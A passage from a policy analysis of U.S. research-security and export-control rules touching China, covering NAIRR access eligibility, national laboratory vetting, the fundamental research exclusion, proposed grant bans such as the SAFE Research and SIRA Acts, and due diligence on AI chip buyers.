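| Chinese doctoral student at a U.S. university | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| Visiting scholar paid by a Chinese state university | Eligible if the host university counts as the scholar's institution | Eligible if affiliated with the host | Unclear |
| Researcher at a U.S. university with a campus in China | Eligible | Probably barred | Eligible |
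| New start-up with a Chinese investor and a federal grant | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| The same start-up without federal funding | Not eligible | Not eligible | Eligible |

#### The doctoral student

Neither proposal uses nationality to decide who can log in, so a Chinese student qualifies on the same terms as an American one. This looks deliberate, since foreign students do a large share of the AI research at American universities and a rule against Chinese citizens would exclude many people with no connection to the Chinese government.

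A student on a Chinese government scholarship is a harder case under the Great American draft. A scholarship isn't a job, and it doesn't by itself authorise her to act for China. But if the contract requires her to report on her research to an embassy, NSF might reasonably decide that she is acting for the Chinese government. The draft gives no guidance on such reporting requirements.

Both proposals also require her to be "based in" the United States but do not define the phrase. She presumably keeps her access if she visits her parents in Wuhan for three weeks, and loses it if she moves back there to finish her thesis. It is less clear whether an American professor keeps access during a sabbatical year in Paris. NSF could settle most of these cases by asking where the person mainly works and by separately blocking logins from listed countries.

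#### The visiting scholar

Suppose a professor at a state university in Nanjing spends a year at the University of Michigan while the Nanjing university continues to pay her salary. Under the CREATE AI Act substitute, she qualifies if Michigan gives her an affiliation and she counts as based in the United States for the year. The research-security laws that the substitute applies may require her to disclose the salary, but a disclosure requirement does not bar her. The lack of any rule about who else employs her is probably the substitute's most serious gap, since the Nanjing university answers to the Chinese state and can ask her for the results.

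The Great American draft comes closer to covering her because it excludes anyone "employed by a foreign country". But her employer is a university, and universities usually have their own legal identity, so a lawyer for Michigan could argue that she doesn't work for China any more than a professor at Berkeley works for the United States. Commerce's supply-chain rules avoid this problem by covering people who work for an organisation that a foreign adversary mostly funds, and the draft could borrow that wording.

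The draft also puts this exclusion under the heading "Excluded entities", though it applies only to individuals. A court would follow the text over the heading, but the mismatch suggests that the drafters hadn't decided whether to exclude entities or individuals.

#### The campus in China

The substitute states that "a qualified entity may not operate within a foreign country of concern". Duke University and Wuhan University have a joint-venture university in Kunshan, near Shanghai. If that counts as Duke operating in China, nobody at Duke can use the NAIRR, including an American cancer researcher in North Carolina who has never been to Kunshan. Duke could reply that the joint venture is a separate institution, and the substitute doesn't define "operate" clearly enough to settle the point. A recruiting office in Beijing or a summer course in Shanghai might also count.

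Federal agencies are also qualified entities, and the State Department has an embassy in Beijing. Read literally, the substitute excludes the department's employees from an American government resource because the department conducts diplomacy with China, a result Congress can't have intended.

The sentence also reads as a ban on operating in China, though it seems meant to decide who can use the NAIRR. It leaves unclear what happens to an organisation that opens an office there after its researchers have received computing time.

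The concern behind the rule is real, because a university with a campus in China has staff, partners and computer networks there, and local officials can put pressure on it. But excluding the whole university is a blunt response, especially when a scholar whom the Chinese state pays directly can qualify through another university.

NSF took a narrower approach when it invited bids to run the operations centre. It required any U.S. university that wanted to spend some of the money at a foreign branch campus to explain the benefit and show why its U.S. campus couldn't do the work. Congress could adapt this approach by forbidding anyone to use the NAIRR from a campus in a listed country or to share an account with people there. The Great American draft already comes close to this, because staff who live and work in Kunshan are not based in the United States.

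#### The start-up

Neither proposal requires a check on a company's investors. Under the CREATE AI Act substitute, a start-up must be a small business that has received federal funding. The agency that funded it may have checked its foreign ties, but the substitute doesn't require this, and an investor may have come in after the grant.

The substitute also sets aside the Small Business Administration's rule on affiliates, which normally adds a company's employees to those of any business that controls it. This helps start-ups backed by venture capital, which might otherwise count as large because of their investors' other companies. As a side effect, a Chinese investor's size doesn't matter either. The Small Business Act still requires a small business to be independently owned and operated, which should exclude an ordinary subsidiary.

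The Great American draft has no such requirement. Suppose an AI company in Beijing opened a 40-person subsidiary in Seattle two years ago. The subsidiary is arguably based in the United States, and young and small enough to qualify. Its engineers work for a private company, so they aren't employed by China. They could apply for free computing time, but BIS would presume denial if the same parent wanted advanced chips for a subsidiary in Singapore.

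NSF could try to exclude the Seattle subsidiary through the security requirements that the draft directs it to set, but it would be safer for Congress to write an ownership test into the law. The ultimate-parent test that BIS uses for chips would work. A start-up that is 5 percent owned by a Chinese fund would still qualify, though NSF could ask it to disclose the stake. Both proposals cite the 2022 research law, but neither extends that law's ban on Pentagon-listed companies to the NAIRR.

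#### The people who run it

The substitute's rule for staff is stricter than its rule for users. A Chinese doctoral student could use the NAIRR but not take a part-time job answering other users' questions. A British engineer on a work visa couldn't take the job either, but a Chinese citizen with permanent residency could.

A stricter rule for staff makes some sense, because an administrator may be able to see many users' data. But a person who writes training materials poses no such risk. The rule would also require the San Diego and Texas centres to keep some of their own employees off the project. Applying it only to staff with privileged access to the computers or to private data would address the danger and exclude fewer employees.

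The restriction also has a drafting error. It covers staff hired "under this subsection", meaning subsection (e), but the power to hire them is in subsection (d), so someone could argue that the restriction covers nobody.

### How agencies check users now

An application to the NAIRR pilot is mostly a scientific proposal. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main document is at most three pages and must justify the amount of computing requested. Argonne says that applicants who submit by the 15th of any month get a decision by the end of that month, and that successful projects run for a year. The programme considers only requests made from an institutional email address.

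An email address is useful evidence of affiliation, but it doesn't show where someone is or who else pays them. A visiting scholar can have one, and a former student's address may keep working after the student moves abroad. The review also focuses on the project, so reviewers learn little about each student who will later use the account.

Each provider sets its own privacy and security measures, and some resources have stricter eligibility rules than the programme as a whole. Two members of the same approved team may therefore get different treatment depending on which computer they want to use.

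The Great American draft would make this loose system strict, at least formally, by requiring NSF to "ensure" that every individual with access qualifies. If the pilot's 900 teams and educators had five users each, NSF would have to check 4,500 people. At an hour per person, that would take two or three employees a year, which is affordable. But an hour is enough to confirm someone's job title, not to discover that they secretly work for a foreign ministry, so NSF couldn't honestly promise that no such person had an account.

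A duty to take reasonable steps would be more realistic. Universities could certify each user's location, employers and funding, and NSF could check a sample. The draft also provides for audits of the research as well as the computers, and allows stricter tiers of access where the risk is higher, which would help concentrate the effort. A class that trains small models on public photographs needs little more than a university login, but a project that uses confidential medical records or an unreleased model needs proper identity checks, and perhaps a secure system from which users can't download the data.

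### Foreign nationals at the national laboratories

The Energy Department already does more checking than NSF. Its Order 142.3B requires laboratories to approve a foreign national's access in advance, whether the person visits or logs in remotely. A Chinese doctoral student whose NAIRR project wins time at Argonne may therefore need separate approval there, while a commercial cloud provider might give her an account within days.

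The department has also introduced a risk matrix that helps laboratories identify unclassified research with serious security or economic implications. GovCIO's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reports that Jeremy Ison, a senior department official, told a House committee that the matrix gives officials a common way to judge how sensitive the work is before they decide on access. The department has expanded its reviews of foreign affiliations. A separate office assesses the risks of its research awards before and after the money goes out, and can require changes or refuse funding.

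This approach has a clear advantage over a list of eligible people, because the same researcher can be a small risk on a climate model and a large one on a new kind of battery. But it takes time and expert judgment, and there are many people to assess. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, had access to the national laboratories' premises, information or technology in the 2023 fiscal year. Congress has since imposed a much stricter rule on the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Since April 2025, they have needed a waiver to admit citizens of China, Russia and a few other countries beyond their public areas.

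PolicyRisk's *President Unleashes AI 'Genesis Mission' for Science Revolution* says the order requires strict, uniform data-access and cybersecurity rules for outside collaborators on the Genesis Mission platform, and procedures for vetting and authorising users. Morgan Lewis' *White House Launches Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery* (2025) warns companies that working with the Department of Energy may also bring export controls and limits on foreign nationals' access. A foreign researcher who is eligible to use the platform could still need an export licence before seeing controlled technology on it.

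The Energy Department will have to decide how far to rely on other agencies' checks. Ashley Atkins, the deputy director of the NAIRR operations centre, told Bruch that the centre supports the Genesis Mission by giving more researchers access to computing and data. If a NAIRR account ever gives access to the platform's sensitive datasets, the department should first conduct its own review, because the NAIRR may have checked little more than the lead researcher's proposal and email address.

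## Applying the restrictions to research collaboration

An American laboratory that works with a Chinese university has to check both export controls, which limit what it can share no matter who funds the work, and the conditions on its grants, which increasingly limit whom it can work with on government money. Most academic AI research falls outside export controls because the EAR don't cover results that the researchers are free to publish and intend to publish. Congress and the research agencies have therefore relied mainly on grant conditions, and in 2026 several of them moved from asking about foreign ties to banning some.

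### The 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, U.S. officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American science to build weapons. The Defense Department and NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, which concluded in 1982 that a lot of U.S. technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication. That finding led to President Reagan's 1985 directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*.

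The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. If national security requires control over such research, the agency paying for it is supposed to decide to classify it before making the award. Agencies can't restrict unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

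That exception leaves Congress free to add any restrictions. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive while universities were still celebrating it. The policy has nevertheless lasted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded in 2024 that the policy's principles remain valid, even though academic research is now closer to commercial products and commercial technology matters more to militaries.

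### The test in the export rules

The EAR version goes further than the directive. Section 734.8, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, applies to research in science, engineering or mathematics, whether or not it is done at a university or federally funded. The results must be of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. If the research meets these conditions, the exclusion covers any technology or software from the project that the researchers intend to publish. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a paper that a journal rejects still qualifies because the test is whether the researchers intended to publish it.

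Several things can take work outside the exclusion:

- **A sponsor's veto.** A sponsor can check a draft for its own confidential information, and a patent review can delay publication for a while. But if the sponsor can consider withholding the results, the University of California warns, the research is no longer fundamental.
- **Limits on who takes part.** LBNL's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, a checklist from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, rules out projects that accept citizenship limits on the team. A university that agrees to keep Chinese students off a project may therefore bring the results under the export controls it was trying to avoid.
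- **Results kept private.** Once the researchers decide to keep a result proprietary, that result becomes subject to the EAR.
- **Controlled inputs.** The exclusion covers what comes out of a project. Confidential chip designs or source code that a company supplies for the work stay controlled.
- **Equipment.** The University of Akron's *Fundamental Research* reminds its staff that the exclusion covers only information, so shipping a server abroad can still need a licence.

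Results can also qualify for the exclusion again once the restrictions on them expire. A general reminder of export laws in a grant doesn't count as a restriction.

In AI, the exclusion matters most when hardware is involved. An unpublished training method, like unpublished model weights, is usually EAR99, so a laboratory can generally send the method to a Chinese university without a licence unless the university's Entity List entry covers it.

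### Foreign students and staff

Because of the same exclusion, most universities never apply for a deemed-export licence when a Chinese student joins an AI laboratory. This is the licence for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The EAR also exclude what students learn in ordinary catalogue courses. Running a program on an H100 doesn't normally release controlled technology either. For most items, BIS counts information as "use" technology only if it covers operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and a user's manual rarely covers all six.

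Problems usually start with a company's confidential files. A university that petitions for an H-1B work visa has to certify whether the employee will need an export licence, but no form requires it to consider the question when a student on an ordinary student visa changes projects halfway through her doctorate.

### Planning a joint project

A laboratory considering joint AI work with a Chinese university can go through these questions in order:

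1. Is the partner on the Entity List, a Treasury sanctions list or one of the Pentagon's lists? Sanctions can block dealings that the EAR would allow.
2. Who is paying, and what do the award terms say about foreign partners?
3. Can every participant publish without anyone's permission, and does the project exclude people by nationality?
4. Will the work use confidential designs, controlled source code or equipment from someone else?
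5. What will the laboratory send or show the partner that it doesn't intend to publish?
6. Does anyone know of a military, intelligence or weapons use? U.S. persons may not support some of that work even if nothing they share is subject to the EAR.

The answers can change during a project, usually when someone decides that a result is worth patenting or selling. The laboratory then has to go through the list again.

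Suppose a laboratory in Ohio and an unlisted university in Hefei want to study why language models give false answers. A private foundation funds the work and puts no limits on publication. Both teams run the same freely available model on their own computers, meet by video every week, and plan to publish the paper, code and data. They need no export licence, and they can exchange drafts and datasets before publication because section 734.7 of the EAR (copy on CustomsMobile) treats material sent to foreign co-authors as published if the sender intends to make it public.

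The project would still need no export licence if the Hefei university were on the Entity List, because the list restricts items subject to the EAR and these results are not. But the Ohio team would have to be more careful about what it shared, because the exclusion doesn't cover training scripts that nobody plans to publish, and sending them to a listed university could need a licence.

The two teams then decide to make training faster. A chipmaker gives the Ohio laboratory design files for an unreleased AI chip, on condition that it keeps them secret. The laboratory still intends to publish its method, but it needs a licence to send the files to Hefei, and BIS would probably refuse. It would also need a licence to send an H100 server there. The simplest solution is to keep the files in Ohio and let the Hefei team test the method on chips it already has.

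Showing the files to a Chinese doctoral student in the Ohio laboratory is a deemed export to China. But BIS left deemed exports out of the licence requirement it created for AI chip technology in 2022, so the laboratory needs a licence only if another control covers the files. It should ask the chipmaker for their export classification before she opens them.

### Research inside companies

Company research can qualify on the same terms. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) covered it in a separate clause, which applied once a company's scientists were free to publish without restriction or delay for commercial reasons. BIS rewrote the section in 2016, and the present definition does not depend on who employs the researchers.

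The Financial Times reported in 2019 that researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing had co-written three AI papers with people from the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military runs. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015, but published papers aren't subject to the EAR, so the listing didn't prevent them.

Leading AI companies now keep many of their best methods secret, and the law treats secret methods differently from published ones. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. Anyone can read the paper, and a researcher in Shanghai can discuss it with the people who wrote it.

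On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They restricted access to the findings, consulted the U.S. government on what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods.

Since the companies don't intend to publish those methods, the fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover them. They are therefore subject to the EAR, though sharing them doesn't necessarily need a licence. ECCN 5E002 of the EAR controls technology for developing software that breaks encryption to recover keys or messages, and a written method might fall under it. If it does, emailing it to a cryptographer in Beijing would need a licence, and the companies would also have to check each foreign colleague abroad. An exception for encryption lets American companies share some technology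 with their own foreign employees.

Export law would not have stopped either company from publishing a written explanation of the attack. The EAR apply here because the companies chose secrecy, and would stop applying to anything they later published. The exclusion therefore separates dangerous findings from harmless ones poorly, and it was never designed to do so. The 1985 directive left that task to classification, but only for government-funded research. For private research, the government depends largely on companies choosing to contact it first, as both did here.

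Secrecy also hurts defenders because outside experts can't check the attack or look for related ones. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. The companies responded by announcing the weaknesses and supporting a faster move to newer standards, which warns defenders without revealing the method.

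### Conditions on federal grants

Grant conditions can apply even when all of a project's results can be published. Most current conditions grew out of National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The table follows the list in the Association of American Universities' (AAU) *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026).

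| Condition | What it requires | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Researchers report their foreign and domestic funding and support on a common form | Six large agencies used the form |
| Malign talent programmes | Researchers certify that they take no part in one | NSF, NIH, Energy, Defense and Agriculture required it |
| Training | Researchers complete recent research-security training | In force at Energy, NSF and Agriculture; NIH was to follow in May and NASA in August |
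| Security programmes | Universities with over $50 million a year in federal research money certify that they have one | Agencies had not yet put the certification into effect |
| Reports to NSF | Universities report gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from countries of concern each year | In force |

Under the 2022 law, a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" offers a researcher pay or other benefits in return for something improper, such as handing over intellectual property without permission, hiding the arrangement or signing a contract they can't leave. The program must also be linked to a country of concern or to certain listed institutions. A job offer from China doesn't meet the definition on its own, and neither does giving a talk in Beijing or co-writing a paper with someone there.

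These rules punish concealment more than collaboration. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber in 2021 of lying to federal investigators about his paid work for a university in Wuhan. If he had disclosed the arrangement, the agencies could have decided whether to fund him.

The Pentagon has gone beyond disclosure requirements by listing, under section 1286 of the 2019 defence act, foreign institutions that it considers a threat to research. A January 2026 memo also prohibits collaboration with companies on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, and bars equipment from them. The Pentagon updated the section 1286 list in July, and China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reports that the additions include some of China's most prominent universities.

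The Pentagon then told 30 American universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). All 30 complied. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 terminations or related actions, including "precautionary" ones involving institutions not on the list. The Pentagon praised seven universities for doing more than the minimum. Universities that see this will reasonably conclude that it is safer to cut a lawful tie than to defend it.

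NSF intends to follow in 2027 with a policy that, according to GovCIO, would forbid using NSF money for research with institutions on restricted lists and bar payments to senior researchers who hold positions at those institutions or accept their funding. Universities would have to enforce these rules themselves. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, describes the policy as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban. NSF still has to take public comments. It should also explain which statute it relies on, since NSDD-189 prohibits agencies from restricting unclassified fundamental research without one. NSF could answer that declining to fund a collaboration isn't the same as restricting it, but the effect would be much the same for a researcher with no other funder.

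### The SAFE Research Act

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed a much broader ban in August 2025. His SAFE Research Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), would have denied federal science grants to university researchers if they or their collaborators had ties to a "hostile foreign entity" at any time in the five years before the researchers applied.

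The bill defined such entities by reference to twelve government lists, but it also covered some unlisted institutions. An unlisted university could qualify if it was subject to the "jurisdiction or influence" of an adversary's government and did academic work that materially supported activities such as surveillance or the development of dual-use goods. Most large Chinese universities with an engineering department would be at risk of qualifying.

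Suppose a professor in Ohio applies for a grant in 2027. In 2024 she wrote one paper with a researcher at Beihang University, a Beijing institution on the Entity List. The bill exempted past ties that ended within 90 days of enactment, but the tie here is her co-author's job at Beihang. She could stop writing papers with him and still be ineligible, because the tie ends only if he leaves the university.

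The bill's drafting made this worse. The bill defined a "covered research collaborator" as someone in or tied to an adversary country with whom the applicant had worked, published, shared a grant or had an advising relationship in the past five years. But the ban itself used the undefined term "research collaborator(s)", so a strict agency could have gone back further than five years or counted someone the applicant had barely worked with.

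For five years after a grant ended, the researcher would also have needed written permission from a senior official to share unpublished results or related "expertise" with a hostile entity. Her university would have had to certify each year that nobody had done so. Universities with certain partnerships with such entities would have lost all Defense Department money, even if the partnership was a language course. Agencies could have waived the bans case by case on national security grounds, but would have had to explain each waiver to Congress.

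The House included the act in its version of the 2026 defence bill, but the final law left it out (McKenzie, 2025, *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*). Congress instead extended an existing limit on Pentagon funding by a year. The limit applies when a researcher receives support from an institution on the section 1286 list (AAU, *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*). The Pentagon can grant waivers. The limit is far narrower than Moolenaar's bill because it depends on who supports the researcher now and does not count past co-authorship.

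The SAFE Research Act is not law, and the limit that Congress chose seems likely to continue. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would extend the limit again and write the Pentagon's research security programme into law.

### One ban from fourteen lists

Moolenaar introduced a different bill, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act, as H.R. 8901 on 19 May 2026, five days after Senator Jim Banks introduced the Senate version, S. 4525. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft text, *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), would forbid using federal research money to collaborate with anyone on fourteen named government lists or on any similar list that certain officials designate.

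The SIRA Act drops the look-back, so the professor in Ohio could apply for a grant despite her 2024 paper, as long as she didn't use the grant to work with a listed university. The act would also give agencies a second ground for waivers, letting them allow a collaboration that was essential to a specific scientific, health or security goal and had no realistic substitute.

The SIRA Act's ban would cover any "individual associated with" a listed institution, but the bill doesn't say whether that includes a former student. The lists also serve different purposes. BIS puts companies and universities on its Unverified List when it can't confirm who they are or what they do with American goods. That is a reason to ask questions, but a weak reason to ban all joint research. The law firm Choate warns in *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026)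 that the ban would cover routine research activities.

A June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would address some of these problems. It would let researchers use public data and exempt co-authorship of papers with at least 25 authors or ten institutions. Many AI papers have that many authors. But the bill lists joint research separately from co-authorship, so a large team could be allowed to co-author a paper with a listed university and still break the law by doing the research with it.

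The American Institute of Physics tracker *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026) lists six Republican co-sponsors for the House bill, no Democratic co-sponsors and no action since its introduction. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it, alone or as part of another act.

### Evidence on benefits and harms

The largest study of U.S.–China collaboration in AI found that joint papers were cited more than matched papers involving only one of the two countries. AlShebli and colleagues (2024), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, analysed about 5 million papers and 350,000 scientists. Matching can't rule out that stronger researchers are more likely to find partners abroad, so collaboration itself may explain only part of the difference. The study also found that such collaborations are rare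 compared with each country's total output.

Growth in joint U.S.–China AI research had slowed before the latest restrictions. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2023, the number of joint papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but rose only 2.1 percent in 2021. The pandemic and the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign of prosecutions from 2018 to 2022, were both under way that year, and the totals don't show how much either contributed to the slowdown.

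Federal investigations of foreign ties appear to have reduced some scientists' output. Jia and colleagues (2024) followed more than 113,000 U.S. scientists, mostly in the life sciences, before and after the National Institutes of Health began its investigations in 2018. Those who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than those who had worked with partners elsewhere. AI researchers may respond differently, since many can move to companies that don't need federal grants.

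*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying again. Worried scientists had more reason to respond, so the true shares may be lower. Even if they were half as large, they would be a serious problem for agencies that want the best applicants.

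The United States depends heavily on this group in AI. MacroPolo, a think tank, traced the careers of leading researchers through papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. In 2022, 47 percent of the researchers had undergraduate degrees from China. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent had undergraduate degrees from China and 37 percent from the United States.

Fear hasn't yet driven Chinese AI researchers out of the United States in large numbers. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one. But China now depends less on American training. Zegart and Johnston (2025) of Stanford's Hoover Institution found career records for 201 of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers, and 111 of them had studied and worked only in China. Keeping Chinese students out of American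 laboratories would not have prevented most of the 201 careers.

The best evidence of harm comes from Moolenaar's committee. In September 2025 it reported finding about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese co-authors. More than half involved institutions tied to China's defence research and industry. In one project, funded by the Navy, the Army and NASA, researchers from Arizona State University and the University of Texas worked with colleagues at Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong University on decision-making under uncertainty. The committee said this research had uses in electronic warfare and cyber defence.

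It is hard to defend spending Pentagon money on joint work with a university that designs China's missiles and military aircraft. But the number of joint papers measures contact and is weak evidence of what China gained, because anyone in Beijing could read the published results. A partner also gets early access, unpublished data and practical knowledge from working together, and nobody has measured how much of that reached the Chinese military.

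### What the universities and the committee want

Universities accept restrictions on individual projects. APLU and AAU (2025), which represent most large research universities, supported the limit that Congress extended, because the Pentagon can judge each project and each researcher's funding. They opposed a Senate provision that would have cut off any university with a contract in a covered nation, since it would have affected history courses and the exchange of earthquake data. They also pointed out that universities have no power to track former employees, which one House provision would have required them to do. In a letter that AAVMC (2025) posted, other higher-education groups called the SAFE Research Act "problematically broad" and said it duplicated existing rules.

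Moolenaar replies that voluntary caution has failed and that taxpayers shouldn't pay for an adversary's research. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research from China* (2026) states, "The CCP should not get a single dime, directly or indirectly." The committee can also point to the audits, which showed that universities subject to disclosure rules for years still had dozens of relationships that they ended once the Pentagon asked. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* found further money from institutions on government watch lists.

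The committee is right that disclosure alone was too weak for work with military universities. Some universities didn't examine their partners closely until their funding was at risk. The universities have the better argument about the look-back, which would punish people for papers that were legal when they wrote them, without recovering what those papers contained. A ban on using federal money for new work with institutions tied to the Chinese military, with a published reason for each listing, would address the committee's strongest examples and leave the professor in Ohio free to apply.

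### Safety research with Chinese scientists

None of these rules specially protects AI safety research. The EAR doesn't cover publishable research, whether it studies why models deceive users or how to make them faster. The U.S.-China science and technology agreement doesn't protect safety research either. The two governments renewed it in December 2024 only for basic research between government agencies, and the State Department said the agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI.

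The publication test is also a particular problem for safety researchers, because some of what they most need to share is unsafe to publish. An American team that finds a reliable way around the safeguards of a widely used Chinese model should be able to warn the developer privately. But the fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover a method the team doesn't intend to publish. The method would often be EAR99 and need no licence, but one could be required if the developer is listed or the method reveals how to make a pathogen. A cautious university lawyer might well tell the team to say nothing.

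When BIS controlled technology for hacking software in 2021, it excluded "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" so that security researchers could report flaws across borders. It could write a similar exception for warnings about dangerous AI behaviour, limited to what the developer needs to fix the problem.

The restrictions are harder to apply to federally funded research. The SIRA Act's waiver could cover joint safety work, since it is hard to test Chinese models with the people who built them any other way. But the head of an agency would have to approve each project and justify it to Congress within 30 days, and few agency heads would do that for a small grant to a young researcher. Congress could instead exempt publishable safety research with institutions that have no military ties, and require the American team to keep confidential designs and unreleased models out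 of the project.

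## Checking customers and enforcing the rules

Finding out who will use an AI chip can be harder than asking a visiting scholar who employs her, because the chip may pass through four or five companies first, and each may know only its own supplier and customer. The controls on chips and rented computing therefore depend on how closely companies check their customers and on whether the government notices when a customer lies.

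### One sale

Suppose an American chip designer sells 2,000 H200s to a server builder in Taiwan. The builder installs them in 250 servers for a new data-centre company in Seoul, which will rent 1,600 of the chips to an AI start-up in Singapore. The start-up belongs to a company in Hangzhou. Exporting the chips to South Korea doesn't in itself require a licence, but section 744.24 requires one if the seller knows that this much computing power is going to a Chinese-owned customer.

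| Company | What it can easily see | What it needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The server builder and its past orders | Where the builder's ultimate parent is, and who will get the servers |
| Server builder | The delivery address and the order | Whether the Seoul company is genuine, who owns it and whom it will serve |
| Data-centre company | The tenant's contract, payments and use of the chips | Where the tenant's ultimate parent is, and whether the tenant is renting for someone else |
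| Start-up | Its own owner and its own work | Nothing more, but it must not lie to the others |

The pressure falls on the chip designer because U.S. officials can punish it far more easily than the start-up, even though the start-up has the relevant information and the designer knows the least. Certificates are supposed to make up for the designer's lack of information. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends that each customer certify where its ultimate parent is based, where it will install the chips and what it will do with them. The customer should also pass the EAR's requirements on to its own customers.

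Checks can start even earlier, at the foundry. In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security sought to improve the vetting of foundries' new customers and the reporting of transactions with newer customers that might divert chips.

### What counts as knowledge

The EAR's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can have it without proof. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a seller can rely on what the customer tells it unless there is a "red flag", meaning something abnormal that suggests a forbidden use, user or destination. One of BIS's examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.

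A seller that sees a red flag has to ask about it. If the answers explain it, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or take the facts to BIS, for example by applying for a licence. A seller that ships anyway risks being found to have known that the sale broke the rules.

BIS usually treats a policy of keeping the sales staff ignorant as a reason for a heavier penalty. It can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole company. If a salesman at the server builder hears over dinner that the Seoul company has a big client in Hangzhou, the builder may be liable even if he never tells the compliance office.

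The November 2026 rule seems to require more than this. In its introduction, BIS states that data centres, foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Yet the licence requirement in section 744.24 still applies only to someone with knowledge, and under the older guidance a seller without a red flag has no general duty to check what the customer says. The safest course is to ask about ownership in every sale of advanced chips. BIS should state that duty plainly in the guidance, because a small distributor is more likely to read the guidance than the introduction to a rule.

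### Red flags for AI chips

BIS's 2025 guidance lists eleven red flags for AI chips. Several would apply to the Seoul company or its tenant:

- The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
- The customer has little or no presence online, or its address is a virtual office or a shipping company.
- The data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.
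- A cloud provider can't confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China.
- The seller can't find out where the customer's ultimate parent is based.

The October 2022 flag applies to many honest companies, because much of the AI data-centre business started after that date. It is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, but still a reason for the seller to ask for better evidence.

The customer's power supply is a more useful test because it is hard to fake. A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 250 such servers need about 2.5 megawatts before cooling. If a Seoul company can't show a contract for that much power, the servers are probably going somewhere else. BIS recommends getting a written statement from the data centre that the customer may operate there, and preferably a visit by the supplier or an independent auditor.

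The guidance from BIS recommended extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more, but that figure is now out of date. Ten megawatts could power nearly 8,000 H100s if cooling used no electricity. The threshold in section 744.24 is equivalent to 757 H100s, which need only about 1 megawatt. An exporter that still screens data centres using the older figure will miss many that now need a licence.

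### Tracing the owner

To check its tenant, the Seoul company can start with Singapore's company register. Suppose the register names a single shareholder, a holding company in the British Virgin Islands. That company's shareholders aren't public, so the Seoul company has to ask the tenant for a certified list of them, then repeat the search for each company on the list until it finds the ultimate owners.

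If a tenant refuses to say who owns it or gives an incomplete answer, BIS's 2025 guidance treats that as a red flag, and the operator has to stop even without proof that the owner is Chinese. This is the most useful part of the guidance for ownership checks, because a customer that hides its owner loses the sale.

An ownership check works less well against a tenant that produces a complete but false ownership chart, with a friend's name in place of the real owner. The operator then has to look for other signs. BIS suggests checking whether a new customer shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, or wants a product that the supplier originally designed for a listed company. Checking who pays the bills also helps.

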